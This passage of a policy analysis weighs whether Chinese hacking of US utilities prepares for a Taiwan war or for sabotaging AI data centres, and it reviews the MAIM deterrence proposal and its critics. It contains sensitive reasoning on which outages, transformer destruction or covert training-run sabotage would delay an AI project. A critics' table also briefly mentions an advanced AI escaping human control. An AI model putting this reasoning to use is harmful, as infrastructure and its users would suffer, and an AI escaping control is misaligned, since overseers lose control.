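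The Taiwan section of the 2026 assessment explains why China might want to deter or delay American forces. In the passage IAPP reproduced, the intelligence community judged that Beijing's decision on whether to use force would depend partly on whether the United States would intervene. It also said that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would carry a high risk of failure, especially against American forces. Keeping those forces away or delaying them by a week would improve China's odds.

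### The meeting in Geneva

The most direct evidence linking the intrusions to Taiwan comes from a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. Dustin Volz described the meeting in an April 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, citing people familiar with the talks.

The American delegation raised the intrusions and tried to convey how dangerous Washington considered prepositioning in civilian infrastructure. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then linked the hacking to American support for Taiwan. He did not say that China was responsible. According to Volz's sources, his remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. They were startled, because Chinese officials had previously denied any role or blamed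 criminals.

If the Americans understood Wang correctly, Beijing was beginning to use the access as a deterrent. A private remark suits this purpose because it lets one government reveal to another that it has access, and what issue the access relates to, without identifying any network or withdrawing its public denial.

The account comes from one side, through unnamed officials, and no transcript is public. Wang works for the foreign ministry, while American officials attribute such hacking to China's military and intelligence services, so he may not have known what the operators intended. Chinese diplomats also bring up Taiwan in most disputes with Washington, and listeners who already suspected that the hacking was about Taiwan could have taken a general complaint about arms sales as a confession.

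Even if the account is accurate, it shows only what China wanted the Americans to believe in December 2024, which may not be why the hackers broke in years earlier. A warning about Taiwan would be useful to Beijing whatever the access was for. If some of the access was meant to threaten American AI projects, a Chinese diplomat would have had good reason to mention Taiwan and not AI. Still, nobody has reported a Chinese official linking the intrusions to anything else, and the remark makes the Taiwan reading noticeably more likely than the technical evidence alone does.

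The two governments have since discussed the subject at a higher level. USTRANSCOM's *Cybersecurity Pulse Newsletter* (2026) carried a May 2026 press report in which President Trump told journalists that he and Xi Jinping had talked about cyberattacks and espionage by both countries. The reporters treated this as a rare public acknowledgement of American spying on China. Trump's remark is little evidence of Volt Typhoon's purpose, because it covers attacks and espionage together.

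### China's denials

China publicly denies that it is behind Volt Typhoon, and its officials tend to answer American assessments with general accusations. After the 2025 threat assessment, embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu said the United States had long "hyped up" a Chinese threat to preserve its military dominance, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*.

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, a state body that investigates malicious software, made a more detailed case in three reports in April, July and October 2024. The first argued that Volt Typhoon looked more like Dark Power, a ransomware gang, because some technical traces in the American material matched ones that security companies had linked to the gang. The later reports said US intelligence agencies had invented Volt Typhoon to win larger budgets and the renewal of a law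 that lets them collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The centre also cited Marble, a CIA tool that can disguise the origin of malware, as proof that Americans could have planted false evidence, and it accused the United States of hacking other countries.

Parts of this are true. WikiLeaks published Marble's code in 2017, and it contains text in Chinese and several other languages. The surveillance law was up for renewal in April 2024, and security agencies and vendors do benefit from alarming findings. The strongest point in China's favour is that the US agencies described the hackers' methods in great detail but published little of the evidence connecting the hackers to the Chinese state, so readers have to take much of the attribution on trust.

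The centre's own explanation is much weaker. A ransomware gang locks its victims' files and demands payment, so it has no reason to spend nine months in a water utility's network reading engineering documents. Shared technical traces are poor evidence of a link between groups when several groups can use the same hijacked routers. Marble disguises text inside malware, so it would be little help in framing a group that rarely uses malware.

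The findings of private companies also count against the claim that Washington invented the group. Microsoft, Lumen and Dragos each described intrusions from their own data, and managers at the Littleton utility have spoken publicly about theirs. The allied signatures on the 2024 advisory are weaker evidence than they seem, because the advisory relies on what American investigators saw at the victims. The companies' evidence establishes that the intrusions happened and gives good, though less complete, support for the view that a Chinese group carried them out. If Volz's account is accurate, a Chinese official came close to confirming that view.

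Because China denies breaking in, it cannot also say that it was only spying or that it wanted the access for self-defence. Investigators trying to establish motive therefore have no innocent explanation from Beijing to test.

### Doubts about the plan and the damage

Even if China placed the access, it may not plan to use it. According to The Washington Times (2026), the intelligence community judged in March 2026 that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, have no fixed timetable for unification and would prefer to achieve it without force. On this view, the footholds are a precaution, like the war plans that every large military keeps but seldom carries out.

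That is a good reason not to treat the intrusions as a sign that war is near. They could still be preparation for a war over Taiwan, since China can prepare for one without having decided to fight it.

Espionage also remains a possible motive for some of the intrusions, as Microsoft's original post suggested. Defenders of the war reading can answer that the later evidence of interest in OT came mostly from inside utilities, where Microsoft's view had been limited. That evidence supports their reading for the organisations where investigators found it, but it does not explain why the hackers entered a university or an IT company. Officials who describe the whole campaign as preparation for sabotage extend the finding from the best-documented cases to all the others.

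There is a separate dispute over how much harm the access could do. The 2026 assessment predicts "significant but recoverable disruptions" to US transport if the United States intervened over Taiwan. Officials use much stronger language when urging utilities to spend money. Two months later, a new government web page called CI Fortify warned that Chinese access could "disrupt and destroy" the operational technology running the country, as The Washington Times reported in May 2026. The page described malware as well as access points, although the 2024 advisory had stressed how rarely Volt Typhoon used malware once inside.

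Scholars of cyber conflict have given reasons to expect the milder outcome. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), argued from Russian operations in Ukraine that hackers struggle to achieve speed, strong effects and control at once, and usually have to sacrifice some of one to gain more of another. An attack on many utilities at the same hour would need all three. Some footholds would fail because a password had changed, and some outages would spread to places the attackers wanted to spare. Once the attack began, defenders everywhere would start looking for the remaining footholds.

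Volt Typhoon's patience partly answers Maschmeyer's argument. The group has prepared slowly, apparently so that it can act quickly later, and has spent years learning how particular networks work. Whether this would be enough is unknown, since the group has made no publicly known attempt to cause an outage. Montgomery and Yang argue that the United States tends to underestimate its adversaries, though they work for a Washington think tank that has long pressed for a harder line on China.

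The intelligence community applied the word "recoverable" to transport, and its sentence gives no estimate for power or water. A ten-day disruption to ports would do no lasting damage to the economy, but it could matter a great deal if Beijing's plan depended on those ten days. Whether an attack causes panic or deters a president depends less on the expected damage than on what people fear.

China would also have to weigh the risk that an attack on American civilians would bring the United States into a war it might otherwise have avoided. This risk makes an early strike unattractive if Chinese leaders think the United States is undecided, but it deters them less if they have already concluded that American forces are coming, which is the situation the 2024 assessment described.

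### AI projects in the official account

None of the official US explanations described here includes sabotaging AI projects as a purpose of the access. The 2024 advisory mentions only infrastructure operators, and the cyber section of the 2026 assessment refers to "critical infrastructure and other targets" without naming AI data centres.

The same assessment does treat AI as a central part of the rivalry. It describes China as the most capable competitor to the United States in AI and says Beijing aims to take the lead by 2030 through talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The intelligence community did not connect these ambitions to sabotage, though an analyst could infer a motive from them.

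The omission is only weak evidence against AI-project sabotage. When the agencies wrote the 2024 advisory, the largest AI campuses did not yet exist and nobody had published MAIM. Officials explain a hacker's presence in a power company by motives they already know about, and in 2024 the obvious one was preparation for a war over Taiwan. The agencies also tend to describe their findings by sector, so a public advisory would list a foothold in a utility that powers an AI cluster as an energy-sector compromise.

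## What a loss of power, water or network does to an AI cluster

The harm an outage would do partly determines whether anyone would break into a power company to sabotage an AI project. An AI cluster relies on outside suppliers for electricity, data links and, in many designs, cooling water. Losing any of these can interrupt its work, but a developer can usually recover from a short interruption within hours, and delaying a project by months would take much more than a blackout.

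### Power, water and fibre

The largest clusters can use as much electricity as a big city. The city of San Diego, for example, draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the New Carlisle site, which Amazon and Anthropic share, first in November at about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene about 824 MW. These estimates cover only the computing equipment, not cooling. They also go out of date quickly, since Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

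A campus of this size gets its power from high-voltage transmission lines. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage, and smaller ones on the campus lower it again for the servers.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Clancy and Naugle (2026) point out in *AI Sovereignty* that the newest AI cabinets run too hot for air cooling and need liquid cooling. The liquid usually circulates in a closed loop, which consumes little water. Most of the water is consumed outside the building, where many sites evaporate it to remove the heat.

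The American Security Project, a Washington policy group, writes in *Securing the Stack* (2026) that a medium-sized data centre uses about 110 million gallons of water a year, or roughly 300,000 a day, and that larger ones use up to 5 million a day. The group adds that most of the water systems serving big data-centre districts belong to towns or rural cooperatives with few IT staff.

A site that cools by evaporating water can run on stored water for a while, then has to reduce its computing to match the cooling it has left. Losing town water would barely affect a site that releases heat through dry radiators. A failure of the pumps inside the building is more urgent, because densely packed chips overheat within minutes. The chips should shut themselves down before they are damaged, but the American Security Project warns that cooling failures can damage or destroy hardware.

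Fibre-optic cables carry users' requests, training data and commands from remote staff. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly, but mostly within the campus, so a run at one site can often continue after the outside cables fail, though staff might be unable to monitor it or copy the results elsewhere. A run spread across several sites would stop or slow down without the links between them. Users would lose access immediately unless their requests could take another route. Large sites usually have cables on more than one route, and crews can normally repair a cut cable on land much faster than a utility can replace a transformer.

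### Batteries, generators and spare capacity

A data centre's first protection against a power failure is an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over the moment the voltage drops. NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, describes the common designs in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Most use batteries, which last through a brief disturbance or until a backup generator starts. Others use a heavy spinning flywheel to keep the power on while a diesel engine starts.

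Generators can then run for as long as they have fuel. Many sites store enough for a day or two and then depend on deliveries, for which they would compete with hospitals and military bases in a crisis. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, the US government estimates that more than 35 GW of backup generation is unused nationwide. In October 2026 the government authorised PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., to call on backup generators as a last resort during a supply shortage.

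An AI campus may not have enough generators for its full load. Backup power for a gigawatt of chips is expensive, so the owner of a site that mainly does training might reasonably back up only the cooling, storage and network equipment.

Training can stop and resume because the result matters only when the run is finished. Operators can't delay users' requests in the same way, but each request is separate, so other sites can handle them if they have spare capacity.

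| Protection | Use in training | Use in serving users |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Cover short disturbances and allow time to save the run | Cover short disturbances |
| Backup generators | Keep the run going if they can carry the full load | Keep the service going while fuel lasts |
| On-site power plant | Keeps the run going through a grid outage | Keeps the service going through a grid outage |
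| Checkpoints | Let the run resume near the point where it stopped | No help to users who are waiting |
| Capacity at other sites | Lets the developer resume the run on another suitable cluster | Lets the developer redirect requests |

The American Security Project reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so the other sites may be full. It worries less about AI companies than about the government agencies and infrastructure operators that now use AI models daily. If the armed forces relied on models that ran at a particular campus, an enemy might cut its power for purely military reasons rather than to slow AI development. Iran's Revolutionary Guard struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones in March 2026, and Iranian state media connected the strikes to suspicions that the sites hosted American military and intelligence work.

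### Checkpoints and the cost of an outage

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run. It contains the values the model has learned so far and whatever else the software needs to continue. If the power fails, the developer loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved.

The time lost to one outage has three parts:

time lost = length of the outage + time to restart + half the time between checkpoints

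The last part is an average, because an outage can come just after a checkpoint or just before the next one. If the batteries last long enough to save a new checkpoint, this part falls almost to zero.

Suppose a training run should take 90 days, the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, each outage lasts six hours, and the cluster needs two hours to restart. Each outage then costs the run 8.5 hours on average, including half an hour of work lost since the last checkpoint. That is about 0.4% of the run's 2,160 hours. Delaying the run by six months, or about 4,380 hours, would take around 515 such outages, almost two a day for nine months. The operator would surely find and remove the intruder, or move the run, long before that.

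The result depends on the assumptions, so the table changes one of them at a time.

| Case | Time lost per outage | Share of a 90-day run | Outages needed for a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 8.5 hours | 0.4% | 515 |
| Checkpoints once a day | 20 hours | 0.9% | 219 |
| Restart takes two days | 54.5 hours | 2.5% | 80 |
| Outage lasts a week | 7.1 days | 8% | 26 |
| Outage lasts 30 days | 30.1 days | 33% | 6 |

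A slow restart matters more than infrequent checkpoints. Sudden power loss breaks some components, and a cluster of tens of thousands of chips may need repairs before it can run as one system again. But even if each restart took two days, a saboteur would still need 80 outages.

Developers also have a lot of practice at restarting training runs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware, and still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Many of those faults affected only a few chips, whereas a power cut would stop every chip, so Meta's record is better evidence that checkpoints work than that a whole campus could recover quickly.

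### What a six-month delay would take

To delay a project by six months, a saboteur would have to keep the power off for months or break something that takes months to replace. Opening breakers does neither. If the intruder at the invented utility opened every breaker on the line to the AI campus, the utility could send staff to close them by hand. The blackouts that hackers are publicly known to have caused lasted hours.

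Large transformers are much harder to replace. Manufacturers build them to order, they can weigh hundreds of tons, and American buyers in 2024 and 2025 commonly waited two to four years for a new one. That wait may have changed since, and the delay after an attack would probably be shorter because some utilities keep spares or can borrow them. A big campus usually draws its power through several transformers, so losing one might only reduce its capacity. But if a saboteur destroyed all the transformers feeding a campus and no spares fitted, the campus could be short of grid power for years.

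Damage to the cooling system or the chips could also take months to repair, particularly when every AI company is trying to buy the same equipment.

If the developer had copied its checkpoints to another site, it could continue there without waiting for repairs, provided that it had or could rent a cluster of roughly the right size. Building a new one would be slow. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026, and it considers power the main constraint on construction.

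Losing a site for six months would be serious for a company that had no substitute. If the capacity of the world's largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 1.8 times as large by the time the damaged site reopened.

Access that can only cause short outages is more useful for war preparation than for slowing an AI project. A ten-day outage would lengthen a 90-day training run by about 11%, while the same delay at a port could matter far more in a war over Taiwan. Short outages at an AI cluster might still be worth causing. If two developers were only weeks apart, a ten-day outage could decide which one finished first. A government might also cause a brief outage to show that it could cause a longer one.

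### Who else loses power

Which customers lose power depends on where the failure occurs. If the failed equipment serves only the AI campus, only the campus loses power. A failure at the shared substation in the invented example would also cut off the naval base, the hospital and everyone else on the line. Water pumps and mobile-phone masts need electricity, so an outage that outlasted their backup power would also disrupt services with no direct connection to the substation.

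A regional electricity shortage is different because grid operators and utilities have to choose whom to disconnect. In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power markets, rejected a plan from the grid operator PJM. The plan would have let some large new customers connect without bringing extra supply if they agreed to cut their use before an emergency. According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, PJM therefore can't single out data centres for disconnection before homes, hospitals or schools. The states decide the order of disconnection. FERC commissioner David Rosner thinks data centres without critical functions should be disconnected first.

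An attacker who disabled several power stations would have little control over whether an AI campus lost power. Under a state's rules, the campus might keep running while households lost power, or it might be disconnected first even if the attacker had never considered it. Neither outcome would be strong evidence of what the attacker wanted.

On-site power generation changes who a grid outage would harm. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) draws on more than 350 announced projects that would each need over 100 MW. The developers of the largest ones want to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Others plan to use the grid along with smaller on-site generators. Many large projects never get built as announced.

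A campus with its own power station could keep running through a failure at the local utility. An attack on the campus's station would not affect the utility's other customers unless the station supplied them too. An intruder in that station would have a less obvious military purpose than one in a utility that supplied a naval base, although the military might use the campus's AI models. Some proposals would put data centres in remote places so that attacks harmed fewer bystanders.

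On-site power has its own dependencies. A gas-fired station needs a pipeline, which may also supply homes and other power stations, and an intruder could attack the station's own operational technology. Many campuses with generators next door will still use the grid. In its May 2026 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC calls this arrangement one of the significant ways computing sites interact with the grid.

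New grid rules could also make some campuses better prepared for an attack. FERC has asked regional grid operators to offer flexible service to large customers that can reduce their use on request, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A developer that accepted this service would have to plan for interruptions, and those plans would also help if an attacker caused one.

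### The sudden loss of load in Virginia

Data centres can also disturb the grid that supplies them. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device on a transmission line failed, causing a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then tried several times to restore it. Because the fault was permanent, each attempt made the voltage in the area dip again. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, falling to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

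At the same time, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC found that all of it came from data centres whose own protective equipment had switched them to backup power, and that the utility had disconnected none of them. NERC's review does not name the state, but PJM places the event in the zone of Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia. The region has one of the world's densest concentrations of data centres.

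Most of the lost demand, about 1,260 MW, dropped off the grid at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours. Equipment at some data centres counted voltage dips and, after several in a short time, switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The engineers who set up the transmission line had not planned for this.

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. When demand suddenly falls, frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or cause other machines to disconnect. In 2024 the frequency rose slightly, from the normal 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz, and settled in about four minutes. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to switch off some equipment to lower it. NERC judged that neither change had threatened the grid but warned that larger drops in demand could.

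A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage and caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect as well. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of the demand on its system and the largest such event in its history. Its operators brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes.

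| Date | Demand lost in the Dominion zone | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Failed lightning protection on a line |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 MW | Transmission fault |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW | Mechanical failure on a line |

Sources differ on the size of the February 2025 event. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while Utility Dive, reporting on NERC's annual reliability review, gives 1,800 MW for a loss in the eastern grid that month. Citing the same review, the American Public Power Association reports that data centres caused two losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW. Cryptocurrency mines have also reduced their demand after voltage dips, and NERC published a separate review of these cases in January 2026 (announced in NERC, 2026).

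These events probably did little harm to the data centres. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a switch to backup power is a success for the data centre, because its computers keep working. But he thinks the industry should stop using equipment that counts voltage dips and keeps a site off the grid for hours.

Regulators have begun to act, but the rules are still incomplete. NERC's May 2026 alert asked grid companies to take seven steps, such as collecting data centres' protection settings and installing devices that record disturbances. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for ignoring the steps. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) described the work as urgent because demand could drop or swing within seconds, leaving operators almost no time to respond.

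In July FERC ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. The draft standards cover computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). PJM's filings would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). PJM does not expect NERC's minimum requirements for this until 2027.

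### When a fault looks like an attack

If the July 2026 event had happened during a Taiwan crisis, officials might well have wrongly suspected an attack. Many data centres near the US capital disconnected from the grid within moments of each other, without any order from the grid operator. An attack would have seemed the obvious explanation to officials who knew that Chinese hackers had spent years inside American utilities.

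A real attack could also be mistaken for a fault. If an intruder caused a line to disconnect, the data centres' protective equipment would react as it does to a mechanical failure. The drop in demand would indicate a voltage disturbance but not its cause.

Engineers can usually find the cause by inspecting the line and comparing recordings from the grid with the data centres' logs, but this takes time. PJM and Dominion presented preliminary findings 15 days after the July 2026 event, and NERC published its review almost six months after the July 2024 event. The engineers presumably knew about the broken lightning protection much sooner, but they also had to ask the data centres' owners why the centres had disconnected. During a crisis, a president might have to decide within hours whether an outage was an accident.

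An intruder inside an AI campus might be targeting the power grid rather than the AI. The American Security Project warns that hackers who controlled a large data centre's demand for electricity could use it to destabilise the surrounding grid, so a foothold in the campus could help an attacker prepare for war.

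## Proposals to deter rivals by sabotaging their AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it thinks the project threatens its survival. They want governments to manage the threat of sabotage so that it discourages dangerous projects without starting a war. Their list of possible targets includes power plants, so a state that followed their reasoning could want access to an American electric utility for reasons unrelated to Taiwan.

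### Why a state might sabotage a rival

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a rival's superintelligence would endanger a state whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control might develop weapons that overwhelmed all other countries and perhaps even neutralised their nuclear forces. If the rival lost control, the AI itself could threaten everyone.

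A state that feared either outcome would have to act before the superintelligence existed, because the rival could probably block any later attempt. The three authors consider an "intelligence recursion" the most worrying warning sign. In a recursion, AI systems would do AI research without human help and build their own successors, and a lead of a few months might then grow too large for anyone to close. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, cites projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to interfere.

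The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAD a state threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would strike first, while its rival was still building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat is supposed to deter because a government has less reason to attempt a bid for dominance if it expects rivals to wreck it.

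Beijing probably does not currently see American AI in these terms. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr notes that most reports on official thinking in China describe a gradual competition, with no moment of severe disadvantage approaching. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CNAS, takes a similar view. It says that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans on a wide variety of tasks, is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones, but offer no evidence from China.

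A state with little motive to attack now may still prepare to attack later. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves point out that military hackers need little reason to develop attacks on a rival's AI data centres, since preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of their job. If so, Chinese hackers could have gained access to infrastructure near an AI campus as routine work, before any leader in Beijing worried about superintelligence.

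### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways of stopping an AI project on an escalation ladder, from least to most aggressive. The last column of the table below applies each rung to the invented utility that serves both an AI campus and a naval base.

| Rung | Examples from the proposal | What it could mean at the invented utility |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finding out what a rival's AI project is doing | Copying records of the campus's electricity use |
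| Covert sabotage | Tampering with training data or quietly degrading a training run | Causing small disturbances that look like ordinary faults |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or "nearby power plants" | Opening the breakers that feed the campus |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or power plants | Destroying the substation's transformers |
| Broader hostilities | Threatening assets unrelated to AI | Threatening to cut power to the base or a city |

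Attacks on power plants appear on two rungs. Bombing a plant is a physical attack, which the three authors consider probably unnecessary. Hacking one is an overt cyberattack, because the victim would notice the outage even if it couldn't immediately tell who caused it. An intruder who can open the utility's breakers could therefore carry out an overt cyberattack on the campus without further access. He could also be collecting information, which belongs on the lowest rung.

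At the top rung, a government that wanted Washington to halt an AI project could threaten a port, a water system or a city's electricity, even if none of them served an AI cluster. This makes the defender's problem harder, because US agencies associate the same targets with a war over Taiwan. A foothold hundreds of miles from the nearest AI campus could still be part of a plan to stop American AI, so a defender who ruled out that motive because of distance would be making a mistake. It would probably be a small one, though, since a state would use such threats only after milder steps had failed.

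In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a different escalation ladder. It starts with cyberattacks on training runs and data centres. The next step is untraceable sabotage, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection. The steps after that are frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, then conventional missile strikes on data centres and the grid, and finally nuclear attacks, either directly on AI sites or high above the United States to destroy electronics across a wide area.

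Delaney counts China as having carried out its threat only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. An intruder who can only open breakers would cause a much shorter delay, so such access is better suited to a warning.

### Whether the safeguards would prevent a misreading

Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise that a victim might misread sabotage as the start of a larger attack. They want each side's readiness to sabotage AI projects to be common knowledge, meaning that both governments know of it and each knows that the other knows. A victim would then recognise that an attack on an AI project was not the start of a larger one.

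This could work for an attack that affected only AI. If hackers corrupted the data for a training run, few officials would conclude that China was about to invade Taiwan. At a shared utility, common knowledge would not help officials identify the motive. If Beijing announced that it was prepared to sabotage AI projects, an American official who learned of Chinese hackers there would have one more motive to consider, but the same evidence in the logs.

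An announcement could also be a lie. Suppose Beijing told Washington that its access to utilities near AI campuses was only for restraining American AI. Washington couldn't check this, and it would remember that a Chinese official in Geneva had seemed to link the intrusions to Taiwan. A state preparing for war would have reason to give whichever explanation seemed less alarming.

The second proposed safeguard is to build large data centres in remote places, to keep city residents safe if a data centre is attacked. The proposal compares this to the Cold War practice of putting missile silos far from big cities. Delaney adds that builders who favour MAIM should keep data centres apart from critical military and civilian infrastructure, which would reduce both deaths and the risk of escalation.

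Delaney's version would be much more useful to a defender trying to identify an intruder's motive. A campus in the desert may still draw its power from a substation that also feeds an air base, and an attack on that substation would be as ambiguous as an attack on one in a suburb. If the campus had its own power station that it shared with nobody, an intruder there would be much more likely to be interested in AI, unless the armed forces also relied on the campus's models. The safeguard can't help with campuses that already share a utility, and it wouldn't help investigators understand the access that Chinese hackers have at other utilities.

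Separating the two kinds of target also has a drawback, because it would make the AI campus easier to attack without hurting anyone else, and so perhaps more likely to be attacked. Supporters of MAIM accept this because they want AI projects to remain vulnerable, but a company that had just spent billions on a campus might not accept it.

The third safeguard is to distinguish destabilising AI projects from ordinary uses of AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest inspections and other forms of transparency, so that states don't have to rely on spying and don't attack data centres that only run consumer services. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory to check for military activity.

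Inspections could help a state distinguish AI training from other work before deciding whether to attack, but an attack through the electricity supply can't target training alone. If a company trains a new model in one building of an AI campus and runs models for customers in the next, opening the breaker for the whole campus stops both. Hacking the training software would be far more selective.

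Inspections might also give the defender some evidence about the hackers' motive. If Chinese inspectors had agreed that a campus ran only consumer services, Beijing would have less reason to sabotage it, and war preparation would become a more likely explanation for a break-in at the utility that serves it. But the hackers might have gained their access years before the inspection, or kept it in case the campus was later used for other work.

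### Hidden sabotage and sabotage as a message

MAIM includes two kinds of sabotage that work in opposite ways. For one kind, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states develop cyberattacks that leave few signs of intrusion. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer might blame a disappointing result on its own software. A hidden attack could therefore slow a project with little diplomatic trouble.

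Sabotage would also fail to deter anyone who didn't know it had happened. A company that mistook sabotage for a software fault would fix what it could and try again, and its government would learn nothing about how far a rival was prepared to go. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That is plausible in general, since investors might hesitate to fund a project if they thought someone would probably wreck it.

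The two authors also want attacks to send a message. If other communication fails, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." For this to work, the victim has to know that the damage was deliberate, which activity provoked it, and who was responsible, since a government can't negotiate with an unknown attacker. The victim can't learn any of this from an attack that looks like an accident.

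An outage at the shared utility would be a particularly bad way to send a warning. Suppose Beijing opened the breakers for two hours to warn Washington about a training run. Americans would see a naval base lose power, and if Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan that week, many officials would assume that the war had begun. Beijing could explain privately that it was objecting to the training run, but it would then have to admit to the attack and persuade Washington, which already suspects it of preparing for war, that it had hit the base by accident.

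A state could avoid some of this by attacking the AI company directly. Corrupting a model or disabling the software that manages the company's chips would send a much clearer signal about AI than a power cut would, and it wouldn't affect the Navy. A planner who wanted Washington to understand the message would therefore have good reason to avoid attacking a shared utility, though one who wanted to hide the attack's purpose might prefer that target.

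### The critics' case

Within weeks, three RAND researchers criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). According to Mazarr's summary in a later essay, they found the threat hard to believe because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. They warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and that the result "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

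The RAND researchers also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter rivals. They pointed out, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. A government that expected an attack might as well continue and hope to finish before it came.

The claim about hundreds of targets is debatable. If only a few campuses can train the most advanced models, a saboteur might need to disrupt only those, and hackers with access to utilities' networks could do so without missiles. But a developer could move its work to spare capacity elsewhere, so a lasting delay might still require attacks on many sites.

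In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and find that MAIM lacks or may lack each one.

| Condition for nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is a clear red line | AI improves by small steps, with no obvious point at which to respond |
| A state can see an attack coming | A rival could hide an AI project, and outsiders may misjudge how dangerous it is |
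| The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Weapons for retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether defences would survive an attack by advanced AI |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Developers could rebuild or move their work |
| Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | Governments do not yet widely understand MAIM |

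They add that a threat to sabotage AI could itself be deterred. As they read it, the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres could give states a misleading picture of AI progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also happen faster than spies could report it, and they would have to watch many laboratories at once.

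Arnold describes two possible errors. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and sabotage the project. The United States might also miss a real breakthrough until it was too late to respond. Each government would know that the other could make these mistakes, which would give both a reason to strike early.

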